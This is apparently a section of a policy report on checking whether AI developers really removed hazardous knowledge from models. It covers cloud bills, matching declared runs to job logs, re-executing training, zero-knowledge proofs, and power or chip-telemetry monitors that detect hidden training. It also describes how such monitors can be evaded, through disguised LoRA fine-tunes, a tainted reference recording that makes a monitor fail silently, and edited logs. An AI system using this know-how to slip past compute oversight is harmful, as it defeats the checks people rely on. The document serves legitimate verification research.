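| Owned chips | Hardware and electricity | No cloud bill |
| Managed fine-tuning | Tokens trained | Adds a charge for 5 million tokens |

### The price of cases A and B

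At AWS Labs' example rate of $98.32 an hour for eight H100s, or $12.29 per GPU-hour, case A costs about $18 and case B about $5,100. Prices vary widely between providers and contracts. The cost estimate by Maiwald and colleagues for retraining protein models implies about $3.90 per GPU-hour, which would make case A about $6 and case B about $1,600.

Anthropic's reported compute spending in the first half of 2026 was equivalent to $17.8 billion a year, or about $560 a second. Even at the higher GPU-hour rate, case B costs as much as Anthropic spends in nine seconds, and case A as much as it spends in a thirtieth of a second. The proportions would be nearly the same for the reference developer, whose fleet would cost about $17 billion a year to rent at $3.90 per GPU-hour.

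A run is much more visible on a small customer's bill. If a company normally spends a few hundred dollars a month on one machine, renting 32 machines with fast links between them for an hour and a half would be the largest item on its account. Case A would still look like ordinary use.

### Providers as record keepers and verifiers

Heim and colleagues argue that governments should give cloud providers formal duties in AI regulation, much as they already require banks to keep records and airlines to check passengers' identities. Two of the roles they propose are relevant to small runs. Providers would keep records of who used which hardware, and they would verify what customers declare, for example by comparing a customer's account of several small training runs with its actual use.

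The argument is based on what cloud providers can see without reading a customer's code or data. The evidence comes from public documents, privacy policies and conversations with providers of different sizes.

| Information | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Could a customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Name, billing address, IP address | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Billing | Machine type, number of machines, hours | Yes | Very difficult or impossible |
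| Cluster | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | In part, probably at some cost in speed |
| Machine | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | In part, probably at some cost in speed |
| Content | Code, training data, settings | No | Not applicable |

Billing data is the most reliable kind in the table, and it is also among the least detailed.

The bill is still useful because the developer doesn't control it. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) assumes that a cloud customer controls its own software but not the provider's operating system or hardware. A developer that rents machines can therefore edit its Slurm records but not the provider's count of machine-hours, and an auditor can compare the two. If the provider billed for 4,000 machines and the scheduler logs cover 3,900, the developer has to explain the other 100, which may belong to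 a cluster left out of the audit. This comparison is probably the best use of a bill in checking an unlearning claim, because it tests whether the developer has handed over all its logs.

Bills also give an independent figure for capacity in the fleet-wide balance, although most of that balance's error comes from its other terms.

Providers also meter data entering and leaving a cluster, and sometimes charge for it. At two bytes per weight, the model in case A takes up 140 gigabytes and the one in case B takes up 2 terabytes. If the developer copied a certified model to rented chips elsewhere, the transfer would appear in the provider's traffic records. A certifier who was already suspicious could look for a transfer of the right size at the right time. Large transfers would make a poor general alarm, because AI companies move files of that size for many other reasons.

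A cloud provider's records are less reliable evidence when the provider has a stake in the developer. Heim and colleagues point out that Google builds data centers for its own AI products and that Anthropic has close financial ties with Amazon. They see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" in such cases, and suggest outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme and eventually rules that keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers.

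The proposed scheme would also waive safety rules for smaller customers, exempting many of those whose bills are easiest to read. Billing records could still help after an incident. If a model with restored knowledge turned up in public, investigators could use old bills to find out who had rented suitable machines at the time of the run, even if nobody had examined the bills then.

### Detecting runs split between providers

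A developer might try to stay under a reporting threshold by splitting a large training run across accounts or providers. This is called compute structuring, after the practice of splitting bank deposits to avoid reports. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a way to detect it using records that providers mostly already hold.

The researchers assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, and that those providers can record each job's hardware, duration, network traffic and similar measurements without reading its content. They also assume that providers check who their customers are and share information about large jobs with each other or with a regulator. Such sharing happens only partially today, which the researchers regard as mainly a political problem. Finally, they assume that developers want a new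 frontier model within about 18 months, so a method that forced a hidden run to take three years or more would be good enough.

The provider first records a job as training if the customer declares it as such. Otherwise, the provider compares the job's total operations, operations per second and traffic between machines with a threshold for each. A job above all three thresholds counts as training, a job above one or two as potentially training, and a job below all three as non-training. The suggested threshold for total operations is 10<sup>24</sup>, chosen to catch the pieces of a split run. This is a hundredth of the 10<sup>26</sup> reporting threshold in the former American executive order.

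The second step adds up each customer's flagged jobs over every possible time interval. It combines jobs that ran one after another, and jobs that ran at the same time while exchanging a lot of data. If a combination exceeds the legal threshold, or reaches a rate that would complete a frontier run within three or four years, the customer is selected for inspection.

Seferis and Fist conclude from a case-by-case argument, without experiments, that detection is probably feasible and practical. They argue, for instance, that a customer can disguise a job only by adding activity to it, which can't bring its compute or traffic below the thresholds. They expect the method to fail if developers learn to train separate parts of a frontier model with almost no communication between them. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* objects that the method depends on each provider reliably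 classifying the jobs on its own chips.

Even if the method works as intended, it does not catch runs like cases A and B. Case A runs on one machine, so it has no traffic between machines, and its total compute is hundreds of thousands of times below the 10<sup>24</sup> filter. The provider would record it as non-training unless the customer declared it. Case B might exceed the traffic threshold and count as potentially training, but it would add almost nothing to a sum that has to reach 10<sup>26</sup>.

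The method would also fail to reveal a relearning run by a large developer, because it classifies customers rather than individual runs. About a thousand H100s running at their rated speed could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in three or four years. The reference developer has 500,000, so the method would select it for inspection in every period, whether or not it did a relearning run.

The assumption about time also fails for small runs. A hidden frontier run must be either large enough to notice or too slow to be useful, but a relearning run can finish in minutes on one machine. Seferis and Fist acknowledge a version of this problem, listing the cheap removal of safety training from openly published models as a failure case, though they consider it a concern mostly for future, more capable models. They write that removing a safeguard would ideally cost about as much as training the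 model.

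## Matching declared runs to recorded jobs

After comparing a developer's scheduler logs with its cloud bills, an auditor has some idea whether the logs are complete. The next step is reconciliation, which matches the jobs in those logs to the runs the developer declared. Reconciliation is a good way to confirm that a declared unlearning run took place, but a much weaker way to rule out an undeclared relearning run.

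### How reconciliation works

The developer first gives the auditor a list of every training run it carried out on the certified model. For each run, the list gives the time, the chips, the compute and four hashes, one each for the starting weights, the training data, the code and the final weights. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash completely, and nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash. The developer can therefore commit to a set of weights without showing them to anyone. If the auditor later asks for the weights, a substitute would have the wrong hash.

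The hashes also link the runs to each other. Each run should start from weights that an earlier run on the list produced, so the list forms a chain from the pretrained model to the released version. If the unlearning run ended with one set of weights and the next declared run began with another, the developer has to explain what changed the weights in between. Checking whether customers are using the final weights requires a separate test of the model in service.

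The auditor then matches the list against the log in both directions. For each declared run, the auditor looks for the job or jobs that carried it out and checks that the time, chips and GPU-hours agree. One run may have several log entries, and one entry may cover several runs. For each job in the log, the auditor looks for a declaration that explains it. A fine-tune of the certified model should appear on the list. Any other job needs some other explanation, such as a link to its code or project.

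Finally, the auditor examines a sample closely, by reading the code and data or repeating part of the training. This need not expose trade secrets. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which the developer keeps the evidence and the verifier holds only signed hashes of it. The verifier later picks a random part of the evidence, which the developer must load into a secure environment that reveals only an answer in an agreed format. It is important that the developer commits to all the evidence before learning which part the verifier will pick.

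### Omitted and undeclared runs

Suppose the developer declares case B, the 420 GPU-hour run on a trillion-parameter model, as its unlearning run. The auditor looks for one entry with 256 chips at the stated time. If there isn't one, the developer has to explain why. If there is, the auditor can ask for the files behind the four hashes and repeat some of the training. If the developer stopped halfway, or invented the second half of the record, the record would be false for half the steps, and checking five randomly chosen pieces of the run would expose this 97% of the time. The auditor never has to look at the other jobs, so the size of the fleet doesn't matter.

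Any job in the log could be an undeclared run. If the auditor has explained 99.9% of the reference developer's 3 million jobs, 3,000 remain unexplained, and just one of them could have restored the knowledge. Their total chip time doesn't help the auditor find it, because 3,000 jobs the size of case A, the 1.5 GPU-hour fine-tune, add up to about 4,400 GPU-hours, or 26 parts in a million of the fleet's capacity.

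Even a complete match between declared runs and recorded jobs does not rule out that a run undid the unlearning. A run that accidentally restores knowledge may well be declared as a routine fine-tune, with the right job and hashes. To find out, somebody has to test the model again after each run that follows the unlearning.

### Drawing jobs at random

An auditor who can't examine every job might examine a random sample. If the auditor draws n jobs from a log of N, the chance of including a particular job is n/N. A sample of 1,000 from 3 million jobs would have a 1 in 3,000 chance of including a given relearning run. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to draw 2.85 million jobs.

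Sampling works much better against widespread cheating. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, give the example of a training record in 1,000 pieces, of which a dishonest provider has falsified 100. An auditor who checks only ten pieces has about a 65% chance of finding a false one. When the sample is small compared with the whole, the chance of detection is

1 − (1 − ρ)<sup>m</sup>

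where ρ is the share of pieces that are false and m is the number checked. With a tenth of the pieces false, 29 checks give a 95% chance, whether the record has a thousand pieces or 3 million. With one bad job in 3 million, ρ is so small that only a nearly complete check will do.

Jin and colleagues add that the chance of catching a cheater grows with each new audit, which is true if the person cheats every time. A relearning run need only happen once, and the next period's sample comes from different jobs, so later audits don't make that run more likely to be caught.

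The auditor could instead draw jobs in proportion to the compute they used, which makes any run smaller than the average job less likely to be drawn. The reference developer declared 134 million GPU-hours of use, an average of about 45 GPU-hours for each of its 3 million jobs. Case A used a thirtieth of that average, and case B used about nine times the average. The table gives the chance that a sample includes each run.

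| Run | 1,000 jobs, equal chances | 1,000 jobs, by compute | 30 draws by compute from a category with 4% of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A (1.5 GPU-hours) | 0.03% | 0.001% | 0.0007% |
| Relearning run of O'Brien and colleagues (8.8) | 0.03% | 0.007% | 0.004% |
| Case B (420) | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

### Sampling whole projects

The last column corresponds to the 30 or so project descriptions in the disclosure that Dean and Larsen propose. These projects come from research that does not advance capabilities. In their example, that category takes 4% of compute, or 6.7 million GPU-hours at the reference developer, so a project consisting only of case B would appear in about 0.2% of disclosures. If the company slows down as they recommend, this falls to about 0.07% for the same number of projects, because the category takes 11% of compute in their example of a slower company.

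These figures assume that the company files the run in that category. An unlearning run probably belongs there, since its purpose is to remove an ability, but a relearning run probably doesn't. Dean and Larsen count any work with a positive effect on capabilities as capabilities compute, which would include a fine-tune that makes a model better at answering a customer's biology questions. The disclosure draws no projects from capabilities compute, so the chance of drawing that run would be zero.

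Sampling projects instead of jobs helps with unlearning. A developer that tried 100 settings of case B before choosing one would have used 42,000 GPU-hours on the project, and 30 draws would include it about 17% of the time. Readers of the disclosure would learn that the developer had worked on removal, which is some evidence for its claim. Sampling projects helps much less with relearning, even if the developer extended the sample to every category. The accidental run would be one of perhaps hundreds in a larger fine-tuning project, and a description of the project need not mention it.

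The proposal's sample seems intended to let outsiders judge whether the company has labeled its research honestly, so this isn't a defect. A certifier would instead want to sample with equal probability from the roughly 3,000 jobs that trained some version of the certified model in the earlier example. If the log identified those jobs, a sample of 1,000 would have a one-in-three chance of including any given run. But ten people could look at all 3,000 in two weeks, so there would be little reason to sample.

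### Repeating a declared run

The strongest check on a declared run is to repeat it. The auditor loads the committed starting weights, runs the committed code on the committed data in the same order, and compares the result with the committed final weights. Partial re-execution repeats only some of the steps, starting from weights the developer saved during the run.

Small runs are easier to check by repeating them, since renting the chips to repeat even case B would cost only a few thousand dollars. A certifier could repeat either case in full, but would need a second fleet to repeat everything the reference developer declared.

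The amount of training is therefore not much of an obstacle, but the size of the model can be. Even one training step in case B needs enough chips to hold a trillion-parameter model and its intermediate results. Eight chips would be enough for case A on the separate trusted cluster that Baker and colleagues propose, but case B would probably need a hundred or more.

The results may also differ when nobody has cheated. Chips round every number they store, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because rounding drops the 1. Subtracting first gives 1. A chip splits each large sum among thousands of small processors, and the order in which they finish can vary from run to run. These differences build up over many training steps, so the final weights and their hashes no longer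 match.

Developers can force the chips to work in a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), report that this slows the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s by 1.6% to 8.2%. For case B, 8.2% would be about 34 GPU-hours. They describe a harder problem with very large models, where several chips share the arithmetic of a single layer and must constantly add up one another's results. The standard way to add them is not repeatable for large amounts of data, and the repeatable settings lose 64% to 89% of the bandwidth between chips. They propose writing special software for this step.

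Another approach reproduces the chips' rounding afterward, without changing how the chips run. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) finds that the apparent randomness comes from rounding decisions that software can predict exactly by simulating the chip. This result is for inference. Training is harder to reproduce because each step also includes a backward pass and a weight update, and an error in one step carries over into the next.

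Secrecy is also a problem because the auditor needs the weights, data and code, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. The data for an unlearning run is also sensitive because it includes the hazardous texts that the model is supposed to forget. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that can certify what the chip did without revealing details. They say that several technical problems must still be solved and that early versions may have to compromise on security. One example they give of a claim that could be certified is that a model's training used less than some amount of compute, which would be true of nearly every relearning run.

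A simpler answer is to give trusted outsiders access. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company plans to embed evaluators from several outside organizations and give them access to systems and data comparable to what its internal risk assessment teams have. An evaluator with that access could repeat an unlearning run without the lab releasing the weights.

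Somebody might also design code or data to pass partial re-execution. Baker and colleagues list tests for detecting this among the open research problems. If a run is short, the auditor can avoid some of the difficulty by repeating the whole run.

### Proof-of-learning and weight snapshots

Research on checking training runs began with much smaller models. In 2021, Jia and colleagues introduced proof-of-learning, in which the trainer saves the weights at intervals and records the data used in between. A verifier picks some pairs of neighboring snapshots, repeats the training between them, and checks that the result is close to the later snapshot. They hoped that faking a consistent series of snapshots would take about as much work as training the model. But the verifier has to accept small differences caused by rounding, and later researchers showed that a forger could exploit this tolerance.

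Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) applied a similar idea to arms control. Each AI chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory. Inspectors would later choose some snapshots, and the developer would have to show which training run each one came from. Because the snapshots come from the chips, they could reveal a run the developer didn't declare.

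The title refers to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepMind trained in 2022 on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. By the formula used earlier, that took 5.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, or about 410,000 GPU-hours, nearly a thousand times as many as case B. This difference determines whether the scheme works. Suppose each of the reference developer's chips saves one snapshot a week at a random moment, and inspectors examine 1,000 of the million snapshots from a reporting period. A run as large as Chinchilla's, completed within the period, would leave about 2,400 snapshots, and the inspectors would pick at least one 91% of the time. Case B would leave two or three, and they would pick one about 0.25% of the time. Case A would usually leave none.

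### Newer ways to check a run

*Optimistic* schemes accept the trainer's result unless an auditor repeats the training and disputes it. The two then compare their records to find the first step where their results diverged, and only that step needs settling. The auditor must reproduce the training exactly, but rounding differences between types of GPU prevent that. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) solves the problem by computing at higher precision than the model needs, rounding the results, and having the trainer record its rounding decisions in close cases so that the auditor can copy them. The largest language model in its experiments was GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and the model in case A is about 600 times larger.

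Jin and colleagues' system, AFTUNE, is much closer to what a certifier needs. It lets a customer check that a cloud provider fine-tuned a model as agreed, even if the customer isn't allowed to see the weights. A certifier could use it in the customer's role to check a developer in the provider's role.

AFTUNE divides the run into a grid, with groups of layers along one side and groups of training steps along the other. At the edges of each block in the grid, the provider saves the numbers that pass from one block to the next and sends the customer hashes of them. The customer later chooses blocks to check, and a trusted execution environment (a protected part of a processor that the machine's owner can't read or alter) recomputes them and compares the results with the saved numbers. The comparison allows for small rounding differences, so the training can run on ordinary hardware. Neighboring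 blocks share their edges, so a false block must cause a mismatch somewhere in the grid.

Hashing during training adds the most overhead. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, AFTUNE lengthened training by 14% to 36%, depending on the model and block size. With LoRA, the increase was 14% to 17%. The saved data took up 115 to 315 gigabytes per 2,048 training examples.

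Checking a short run is slow but practical. With default settings, a run that trains the 8-billion-parameter model on 2,048 examples has 128 steps and about 128 blocks. Each block takes 48 seconds to check, so one machine could check them all in under two hours, compared with 76 seconds for the training. Several machines could divide the work, and the checks use the AI chips only to rebuild some of the saved numbers.

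In AFTUNE, the customer supplies the data and settings. A certifier would instead have to read the developer's data and settings and judge whether they could plausibly remove the knowledge. AFTUNE would then establish that the developer used them.

Nobody has shown that it works at frontier scale. Jin and colleagues gave the protected environment 16 gigabytes of memory, the most their platform allowed. A trillion-parameter model with 60 layers has about 33 gigabytes of weights in each layer, so either the blocks would have to be smaller than one layer or the protected memory would have to be larger. Storage looks like less of a problem. At the default settings, a 3,000-step run like case B would save the full weights about 47 times, taking up 94 terabytes, plus the data passed between blocks. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe 81 terabytes as modest compared with the storage that large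 clusters already have.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier confirm that a computation was correct without seeing its inputs. A developer could use one to prove that it ran the declared unlearning code on the committed weights, without showing the auditor the code or the weights. However, producing the proof takes a lot of work.

Of the existing proof systems that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues review, VeriLoRA has gone furthest with fine-tuning. It proves a single LoRA training step on a model of up to 13 billion parameters in about 250 seconds. At that speed, proving case A's 150 steps would take more than ten hours, even if its model had 13 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also point out that such systems first convert the model to a simpler kind of arithmetic, so the proof covers a slightly different computation from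 the one the chips performed. They cite an estimate from Baker and colleagues that proving a training run takes about 500,000 times as much compute as the training. If that held for fine-tuning, proving case A would use about 730,000 GPU-hours, and proving case B would take more than the reference developer's whole capacity for two weeks.

Their own proposal would prove much less. Before training, the developer would publish hashes of the model's design, data and starting weights. During training, it would publish hashes of intermediate results at every step, while devices on the network recorded hashes of the traffic between servers. The auditor would then pick steps at random, which the developer could not predict, and the developer would repeat those calculations and prove that the results matched the published hashes. They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training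 a 405-billion-parameter model, mostly for making the chips produce the same results each time they repeat a calculation.

They have not yet built the design. They expect a working prototype to take about 36 months and list 13 open problems. The design covers the pretraining of dense models, which use all their weights for every token, and leaves mixtures of experts and reinforcement learning for later. They chose pretraining partly because every fine-tuned model descends from a pretrained one. The design would help a certifier establish where a model came from, but it would not cover an unlearning run, which happens after pretraining.

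### Checking a frontier-size fine-tune today

| Method | Largest model in tests | Extra compute | Could it verify case B today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the run with the developer's help | Limited by the cluster | About the same as the run | Probably, within a tolerance |
| *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* | 117 million parameters | At least one full repeat | No |
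| AFTUNE | 14 billion parameters | 14% to 36% more training time, plus checks | Not without further development |
| VeriLoRA | 13 billion parameters, one LoRA step | About 250 seconds per step | No |
| Design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | None | Estimated 2% to 10% | No |

For a trillion-parameter model, a certifier's realistic option is to have the developer repeat the unlearning run while an evaluator watches. The evaluator would choose when the run happens, check the hashes of the inputs, and compare the new weights with the declared ones. Using the developer's own chips and software avoids most of the problems of scale, but it requires trusting them, which is reasonable for a company that has asked for certification and much less so for a rival state. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that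 the technical tools for verifying a treaty are not ready to deploy.

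## Telling training from other work by power and chip telemetry

Reconciliation starts from a list of jobs, so it can miss a relearning run that isn't on the list. The chips still draw power and move data during such a run, and several studies from 2026 test how well an auditor could recognize training from these physical effects alone. The method works very well in the laboratory, often within seconds. For checking an unlearning claim, it helps mainly on chips where nobody should be training anything.

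### Why training leaves a physical mark

Training takes roughly three times as much arithmetic per token as answering a question, because of the backward pass. Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari argue in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that a developer can move around the extra energy this arithmetic uses but can't avoid using it without giving up training.

The factor of three is hard to use directly, because a power meter doesn't count tokens. A chip serving customers uses about as much energy as a chip that trains if it reads three times as much text. Rahman and Tajdari also checked how much arithmetic a chip does for each byte it moves to or from memory. They ran 286 non-training configurations, chosen as difficult cases, on an H100, and 101 (35%) fell within the range for training.

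An auditor has to look at how power and chip readings change over time. Training repeats a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimizer update, which applies the calculated adjustments to the weights. Inference has only the forward pass. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current flowing into a single H200 and found that the update made training stand out most. They expect memory speed to limit the update, which leaves the arithmetic units with less to do, so the power briefly drops.

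Training on many chips has a stronger rhythm. Each chip processes its share of the batch, then the chips combine their adjustments before the next step can begin. Power is high while the chips compute and low while they communicate. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) puts the computing phase at 55% to 80% of each cycle. On production jobs using H100s, a cycle lasts from one second to tens of seconds, according to *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026). Estimates of the drop in power differ widely. The 2025 model assumes a drop of about 30%, while *EasyRider* (2026) says that large clusters may shed 80% to 95% of their load in a fraction of a second.

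Both example runs would have such a rhythm. Case A, the 1.5 GPU-hour fine-tune, takes a step about every 4.4 seconds, completing 150 steps in eleven minutes on eight chips. Case B, the 420 GPU-hour run on a trillion-parameter model, takes a step about every two seconds on 256 chips. Serving customers usually produces no steady rhythm, because requests arrive at random and the software keeps changing which ones it processes together.

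### Meters on a whole building

An outsider without a meter has little evidence for telling training from other work. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI treaties, notes that the data that chips exchange during training stays on the internal network. It adds that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, which by itself does not identify a building as an AI data center.

A meter on the building's power supply could pick up the rhythm of a large training run. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested this on simulated data in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. The pace of a real run drifts because one slow chip delays all the others, so they used a sonar method that follows a tone as its pitch changes. From five minutes of readings, the method detected at least 96% of large training runs that the operator had not tried to hide, with a 1% false alarm rate. The meter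 had to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second.

This method is designed to ignore small runs. In the simulation, one dominant job uses 90% of the power for AI work, and four smaller training runs and four fine-tunes use the rest. Kimpson and colleagues set the alarm threshold with those smaller jobs present, so that they would not trigger it. Each fine-tune uses 1.25% of the AI power. Case B's 256 chips would be about 0.26% of a building with 100,000 chips, which is about a fifth of the share used by one of those fine-tunes.

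Honest operators may also smooth out the power pulses of training before they reach the meter, because large swings in demand can damage equipment and destabilize the electricity grid. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that smoothing software completely removed these pulses on one large cluster. A building's total energy use is also a poor guide to how much hidden work its chips could have done. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates this limit for a single type of chip. To find a run on eight chips, an auditor therefore needs readings from those chips.

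### Counters inside the chip

Nvidia's chips already report basic measurements of their own activity, called telemetry. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine of these counters once a second: how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic in and out of the chip. Reading the counters does not measurably slow the chip, and none of them reveals the model, the code or the training text. Developers would therefore find this method easier to accept than an audit of their data.

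The researchers collected 1,404 runs, totaling about 117 GPU-hours, on nine GPU models ranging from a laptop chip to the B200. Of the runs, 867 were training, and the researchers had tried to disguise nearly half of those. Another 352 were inference, and the remaining 185 included scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, video processing and idle chips.

For each short window of readings, the researchers calculated 166 statistics, such as the average power and how regularly it rose and fell. They then trained a random forest, which takes a vote among 400 decision trees, to label the window as training or not. The version they propose for deployment first separates AI work from everything else, and then separates training from inference. The second stage relies on patterns over time instead of absolute levels of power or memory. These patterns carry over better between models and chips.

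The classifier labeled 98.2% of 30-second windows correctly. It missed about 1% of training windows and wrongly labeled 3.06% of the others as training. With five-second windows, its accuracy was 98.15%. Accuracy stayed above 99% when the researchers tested the classifier on a GPU model they had left out of its training data.

Disguised training is harder to detect, especially when the classifier's training data doesn't include that disguise. The researchers held out each of 20 families of disguise in turn. On servers with several chips, the classifier detected at least 99.6% of the training, which they attribute partly to the extra signals from traffic between chips. The worst result was 42.6%, for disguised LoRA fine-tuning by an evader who could study an earlier version of the classifier. After the researchers added examples of that disguise to the training data, the classifier detected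 all of it.

LoRA changes few weights, so it leaves a smaller trace than full fine-tuning. Many fine-tunes use LoRA, so the worst result is for a kind of run that could easily restore removed knowledge. But a team that restores knowledge by accident has no reason to disguise its run, and a large model needs several chips, which makes the run easier to recognize. The experiments include training runs on models of up to 70 billion parameters and servers with up to eight chips, which reaches the scale of case A. Nobody has tested the method on a run like case B, which spans 32 servers.

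All these figures depend on the readings being genuine. The developer controls the software that reads the counters, and Monfared, Ganji and colleagues warn in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) that current GPUs offer little telemetry an outsider can trust.

### A probe on the power cable

An auditor can measure power with a separate sensor instead of relying on the developer's software. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. The recordings covered 17 openly available language models, with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters, and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models not in its training data.

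The researchers then made 680 recordings of training under four disguises and tested the classifier on each disguise after withholding examples of it. The classifier caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% under the fourth, which again involved LoRA. Adding a rule that detects the brief drop in power during the optimizer update raised this to at least 98%. The probe took 10 million readings a second, but accuracy fell only slightly when the researchers kept one reading in every 256.

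The disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. In the simulation of a building meter, the most effective of eight disguises let 13% of runs go undetected for a whole day, but the operator needed 93% more compute to train the model equally well. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that such overheads make disguise uneconomic at frontier scale, but their argument does not apply to small runs. Doubling the compute of a frontier training run would take tens of millions of extra GPU-hours, while Case A would still use less than 5 GPU-hours at the largest slowdown that Gargiulo and Kulp measured. The extra compute needed for disguise therefore gives a certifier almost no protection against a developer that restores knowledge on purpose.

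The building meter also owes much of its ability to detect training to its long recording time, because even a well-disguised run is recognizable in some five-minute windows. Case A would fill only about two windows.

### Looking for undeclared work

A classifier that learns from examples of training may miss a disguise missing from those examples. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that needs no examples of forbidden work. The operator declares what a chip does, the auditor records the current the chip draws during that work, and a monitor raises an alarm whenever the current looks different. To escape notice, hidden training has to resemble the specific work declared.

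The experiment used one H200, a current probe and a language model of 168 million parameters, and produced 23.4 hours of recordings. Kimpson fitted the monitor only to recordings of the declared work, which consisted of reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. The monitor scored a five-second window starting every second and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows looked wrong.

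The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise. In a continuous day-long test, Kimpson hid training episodes lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes among declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that the recordings captured in full. That count includes 47 episodes that began while an alarm was already on. For the others, which raised new alarms, the median detection delay was 3.0 seconds. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

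These results depend on an honest and complete reference recording. Kimpson used one set of recordings to fit the monitor and another to set the alarm threshold. When both sets contained only text generation, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time, which any auditor would notice. But when idle time was missing from the fitting set and present in the threshold set, the threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no false alarms, so to an auditor it would have looked like a working monitor on a chip with nothing to detect.

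An operator that trains during the reference recording can cause the same silent failure. Kimpson therefore recommends that the auditor witness the recording and later run known training on the chip to check that the monitor responds. But a monitor that catches ordinary training can still miss training that looks more like the declared work. The recording should also cover several days, because a reference made in a few minutes on one day wrongly flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days.

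An alarm from this monitor shows only that the chip did something undeclared. The monitor was in alarm almost continuously during undeclared work unrelated to AI. It also flagged a training run that discarded every update and so left the model unchanged. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an investigation and may have an innocent explanation.

*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tests a verifier fitted only to power readings from training Llama models on a single GPU, with no access to the models' internals, logs or data. The verifier placed the training of Qwen models, a different family, close to the Llama training. Inference and the training of an image model were much further away, while the training of BERT, an older kind of language model, fell near the boundary.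 This suggests that an auditor would not need a separate reference for every language model. It also suggests that training has no single power signature, since training an image model looks quite different from training a language model.

### False alarms on 100,000 chips

These methods are fast enough for small runs. A three-second delay is negligible next to case A's eleven minutes or case B's hour and a half, and even the 36-second unlearning run estimated for the TOFU benchmark would last long enough to be recognized. Larger models may take longer to recognize, because a five-second window is most informative when it contains a complete optimizer update. Cases A and B take a step every 4.4 and 2 seconds, so most windows would contain one, but windows from a job that takes a step every half minute would often contain none.

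False alarms are a much bigger problem. In the example disclosure by Dean and Larsen, 19% of compute goes to serving customers, which would be about 95,000 of the reference developer's chips. If training were forbidden on 100,000 chips, each with its own monitor, one false alarm per 8.8 GPU-hours would mean about 11,000 alarms an hour. If each took 15 minutes to investigate, the auditor would need about 2,800 people working at all times.

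That rate is very uncertain because it rests on a single alarm, and it comes mostly from an idle chip. Kimpson reports the two kinds of declared work separately, along with the highest rate that is plausible given the data.

| Declared work | Hours watched | False alarms | 95% upper bound per chip-hour | Same bound on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 8.35 | 1 | 0.6 | 60,000 an hour |
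| Generating text | 0.475 | 0 | 6.3 | 630,000 an hour |

The true false-alarm rate for generating text could be close to zero, but less than half an hour of recording can't show that. To be 95% confident that 100,000 serving chips would raise no more than one false alarm an hour in total, a researcher would need to record about 300,000 chip-hours of declared work without an alarm. A fleet of 100,000 chips would produce that in three hours, so the first large operator to try the method could settle the question quickly, provided no one was training on those chips at the time.

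The classifier in Rahman and Tajdari's study had an error rate of 3.06%. If it wrongly flagged that share of windows on 100,000 serving chips, about 3,000 chips would look as if they were training at any given moment. The real figure could be higher or lower, because the test data contained many deliberately difficult runs and did not include a server handling many users at once. Rahman and Tajdari note that the classifier's threshold can be adjusted, and they expect a cloud provider to choose one that flags fewer legitimate customers and a regulator looking for hidden training to accept more false alarms in order to miss less.

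Combining readings from neighboring chips should help more. A run like case A occupies a whole eight-chip server, so an auditor could respond only when at least three chips in the same server raise alarms within the same minute. If every chip raised false alarms independently at one per 8.8 hours, this would happen by chance about once every three and a half hours across 100,000 chips, which a single inspector could handle. The rule would miss runs on one or two chips, but those are too few to train a model of 70 billion parameters in the ordinary way.

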